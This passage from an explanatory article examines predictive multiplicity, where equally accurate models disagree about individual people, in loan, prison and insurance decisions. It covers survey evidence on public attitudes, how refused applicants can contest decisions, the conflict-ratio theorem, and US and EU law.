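The main study had 358 usable responses, or about 45 per task. It began with a short lesson in which two AIs each correctly identified four out of five photographs of cats and dogs but made different mistakes. The researchers excluded anyone who twice failed a question about the lesson.

Participants then read about one task and rated four statements from −3 to 3. Two were about outcomes (that the AI would make good decisions, and that it would make fair ones). The other two were about whether using AI was appropriate and whether participants would be comfortable with it making decisions about them. They rated the statements again after learning that a second AI agreed with human experts just as often as the first, but that the two AIs agreed less often with each other.

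In the preregistered test, the average rating didn't change significantly (p = 0.703). When the researchers later separated the statements, ratings of outcomes had fallen by 0.122 points on average, while ratings of appropriateness and comfort had risen by 0.131. The difference between these two shifts was statistically significant but small. A fall of 0.122 is equivalent to one person in eight lowering a rating by one point. The stakes mattered much more, since the first ratings averaged 0.79 for low-stakes tasks and 0.05 for high-stakes ones.

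Meyer and colleagues conclude that people think multiplicity threatens the fairness of outcomes but not the appropriateness of using the model. The evidence is weak. One of the two statements about outcomes was about good decisions, not fair ones. Everyone had taken the lesson on multiplicity before giving any ratings, so the survey could detect only the extra effect of hearing that multiplicity applied to a particular task. No comparison group rated the statements twice without hearing about the second AI, so repetition alone might explain the small shifts.

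### A person, not a coin toss

The survey's clearer results are about what should happen when the two models disagree. Each participant made eight choices between randomly paired options, some of which carried a small cost, such as $5 on an airline ticket. An option that people neither liked nor disliked would be chosen half the time.

| When the models disagree | How often people chose it |
|---|---|
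| Let a human expert decide | 79.5% |
| Train a more complex model and use its result | About 60% |
| Give the person the better outcome | About 58% |
| Use the original model's decision | About 42% |
| Give the person the worse outcome | About 33% |
| Choose the outcome at random | 27.9% |

(The middle four figures follow from the differences between options that Meyer and colleagues report.)

The preference for a human expert was about ten points stronger in high-stakes tasks. Participants also showed this preference before they saw any options. When asked to say in their own words what to do, 244 of the 358 mentioned a person and only ten mentioned chance.

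The paper describes participants as "strongly against" both random choice and using one model. This is well supported for random choice but exaggerated for using one model. The human expert won so often that the other five options averaged only about 44%, so the original model's 42% was close to their average.

The random option also left each disputed case to chance. The survey didn't ask about a lottery for the last few places on a programme, or about drawing one model at random and using it for everyone. Meyer and colleagues suggest that people may prefer an arbitrarily chosen model to a random outcome, even if their own odds are the same, because the model seems more predictable and accountable.

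### What answers to imaginary cases can show

The survey participants had nothing at stake, and nobody told them that the models disagreed about them personally. Meyer and colleagues expect that fairness ratings would fall if people knew this, and they cite research showing that people behave differently in hypothetical situations. So the survey is weak evidence that applicants who were refused a loan wouldn't mind learning that an equally accurate model would have approved it.

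The wording also favoured the human expert. In every scenario, the organisation judged its AI by how often it agreed with human experts, so the expert's answer was in effect treated as correct. But a loan officer can be wrong about whether someone will repay. The costs of consulting an expert were also unrealistically small, since a bank that referred every disputed case might need many more loan officers. Meyer and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest combining models first, then referring only the cases that are still in doubt to a person.

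The main preferences are more believable than the exact percentages. The human expert was the most popular option by a large margin, and the answers people gave in their own words were consistent with this. Random choice was significantly less popular than every other option except giving the person the worse outcome. A bank that planned to decide disputed applications at random should expect complaints, even if philosophers can defend the practice.

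### "Another model would have approved me"

A refused loan applicant's strongest complaint, which doesn't depend on opinion surveys, is that an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. Black and colleagues explain that accuracy used to seem a good enough reason for choosing a model, because people assumed that only one model could be the most accurate. A bank could justify a refusal by saying that it had used the best model. If an equally accurate model would have approved the loan, the bank needs a different reason.

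They also discuss a reply by the legal scholar Pauline Kim, who argues that no one is entitled to one particular model out of several equally accurate ones. For example, someone who misses out on a job because an employer picked a less discriminatory model hasn't lost anything they were entitled to. Black and colleagues answer that accuracy doesn't require any particular prediction about a person either. Both points seem right, so the applicant has no automatic claim to the loan, but the bank can't defend the refusal by accuracy alone.

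The example of the ten loan applicants shows why the complaint can't establish a right to approval. If the bank uses Model A, it refuses applicants 1 and 4, whom Model B would approve. Both can make the same complaint, but applicant 1 would repay the loan and applicant 4 would default.

The complaint is also too easy to make. Black and colleagues note that, in theory, there is always an equally accurate model that would reverse a given person's prediction, although a developer may not be able to find it. For example, someone could copy the bank's model and add an exception that approves one named applicant. In a test on 10,000 loans, changing one prediction changes the accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Every refused applicant could point to a model like this, and a similar exception could refuse any approved applicant.

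Almost any rejected applicant can therefore truthfully say that some accurate model would have approved them. The claim means much more if a large share of the models the bank could realistically have trained would have approved the loan.

### How much the dissenting models prove

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) works out what that share can prove. The paper distinguishes two ways a refusal can be wrong. The first is that the applicant might in fact have repaid. The second is that the bank might have misjudged its own data, because the model's estimate fell below the bank's threshold even though people with the same recorded details repay often enough to pass it.

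Their theorem covers the second kind of mistake. If the bank's model is a random draw from the models its training process could have produced, and the applicant's data are correct, then

chance that the decision is wrong given the data ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

The right-hand side is the conflict ratio. Whichever decision the data warrant, the number of wrong models is at least the size of the smaller group. The comparison models must also be drawn at random, without regard to the applicant, which rules out the copy with a special exception.

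Freiesleben and colleagues treat this as evidence that can justify overturning a decision, but the theorem's lower bound can't show that a refusal is more likely to be wrong than right, because the conflict ratio is never above 0.5.

The conflict ratio also doesn't show whether the bank's model agrees with the majority. Suppose the bank refuses two applicants. For the first, 80 of 100 competing models would also refuse, and for the second, 80 would approve. Both have a conflict ratio of 0.2, but the second has a much stronger complaint because the bank's own methods would usually have led to approval. The majority may be wrong, so this applicant may not deserve the loan. But the bank should have to explain why it is relying on a model that most of the competing models contradict.

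Disagreement among models is therefore a good reason to take a second look at an application, especially when most of them favour the applicant. Approval should depend on what the second look finds.

### What a person would need to contest a decision

An applicant first needs notice that a model influenced the decision and that competing models disagreed about the application. An ambiguity figure on a model card can't provide this, because it describes a whole dataset. The notice should give the number of models that would have approved or denied that person's application, for example, "62 of 100 equally accurate models would have approved your application."

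Freiesleben and colleagues would also let people see the data used about them and test what the model would do with different data. This may help more applicants than the conflict ratio. For example, a bank's file might include a court judgment against someone else with the same name. If the bank's model approves the loan with the judgment removed, the applicant can rely on that result without arguing about other models. Common explanation methods give applicants weaker grounds for a challenge, because they can at most show that the model makes a mistake about someone similar to the applicant.

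The applicant then needs a reviewer who can consider new evidence and change the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who presents earlier drafts of the essay. A loan applicant might submit a new employment contract.

Finally, people affected by a decision need a remedy. For a loan, this can be a new decision within a fixed time. The bank could also set a rule in advance, such as approving a disputed application when most models' outputs support approval, unless the reviewer finds a specific reason to refuse. Remedies are harder to provide when a job or hospital place has already gone to someone else.

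### An appeal that nobody has to file

Many people won't contest a decision even if they can. Singh and Castillo, who studied the Catalan prison tool, point out that neither prisoners nor the staff who assess them can usually see the scoring rule. They suggest giving each prisoner the lowest of the competing models' risk scores, which they call a "built-in appeal".

They tested this on people released in 2019. The basic scoring models wrongly predicted reoffending for 43% of those who didn't reoffend, on average, and the lowest-score policy did so for 28%. But the share of reoffenders whom the models missed rose from 17% to 31%. Among the 1,881 people in the test, this means about 200 fewer wrongly labelled as likely to reoffend and about 75 more reoffenders missed. (The tool now in use misses 84% of reoffenders.)

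Using the lowest risk score that any model gives a person suits a prison better than a bank. Singh and Castillo justify the policy by the legal principle that doubts should favour the defendant, and by the harm an exaggerated risk score does to a prisoner. A loan applicant has no similar claim to the benefit of every doubt. The prison would also have to choose its set of models in advance, since each added model can lower people's scores but never raise them.

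### What the law gives a refused applicant

The reasons American credit law requires lenders to give for a refusal would not answer this complaint. As Black and colleagues described the law in 2022, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act both require lenders to tell refused applicants the main reasons. Lenders had to justify how they made decisions only when they faced a claim of disparate impact. A notice that cites "too little credit history" may correctly describe what the model did, but it doesn't explain why the bank chose a model that gives credit history so much weight. Regulators have recently changed the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so applicants would need to check the current ones.

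In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to contest decisions based solely on automated processing and to express their point of view. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly for credit scoring, so a bank can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having an employee act on the score.

| What the applicant needs | US credit notices | GDPR, for automated decisions |
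|---|---|---|
| Notice | That the lender refused the application | That the decision was automated |
| Reasons | The main reasons for the refusal | Meaningful information about the logic involved |
| Own conflict ratio | Not required | Arguable |
| Reviewer | Not required | A person must be able to intervene |
| Remedy | The applicant can apply again | The applicant can contest the decision, with no guarantee of a different result |

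Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the European right to an explanation should include the uncertainty in a person's own case, which a lender could express as disagreement between models. They present this as an interpretation, not settled law. Their best argument is that a right to contest a decision is little use to someone who has no evidence.

The AI Act has its own right to an explanation, in Article 86, which covers the role a high-risk system played in a decision and the decision's main elements. It can therefore help when a loan officer made the final choice, but it doesn't expressly mention competing models. Applicants should check whether they can use it yet, because the EU has postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems.

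### Reasons and advice that change with the model

Even the reasons lenders already give can depend on an arbitrary choice of model. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, tested this on two credit datasets and one car insurance dataset. They explained the predictions for 1,000 people in each dataset with Shapley values, a standard method that divides a prediction among the features behind it. Across models that performed about equally well, they compared each person's three most important features and whether each feature raised or lowered the person's predicted risk.

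In every version of the experiment, two models gave a person different top-three lists more than 35% of the time. On the credit card data, the figure was at least 51%, even when the models differed only in their random seed. Lists counted as different if even one feature changed, so many of these differences may be minor. Contradictions, in which a top feature counted against the person under one model and in their favour under the other, were much rarer for the models that differed only in seed, at 2% to 8%. They rose to between 37% and 47% when the models also differed in type and settings.

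Models that agreed on a person's risk didn't reliably agree on the reasons, so a low conflict ratio doesn't mean that an applicant can trust the explanation.

The two calibrated lending models from the earlier example show how this affects advice. One uses only job status and the other only housing. A renter with casual work scores 0.50 on both, so the loan is refused under either model and the conflict ratio is zero. But advice based on the first model would be to find a steady job, while advice based on the second would be to buy a home. If the renter finds a steady job but the bank has since switched to the second model, the renter's score is still 0.50.

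Brunet and colleagues show this kind of shift on artificial data but don't measure how often real applicants would get conflicting advice. Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, also warn that a model update can waste a person's efforts even if the wider population hasn't changed.

A bank could reduce the problem by giving only reasons that most of its competing models share. When it gives advice, it could also promise to use the old model for anyone who follows the advice and reapplies within, say, a year. The renter who found a steady job would then score 0.80 and get the loan. However, only 65% of renters with steady jobs repay in this example, which is below the bank's threshold, so the bank would have to honour advice that a better model would not have produced.
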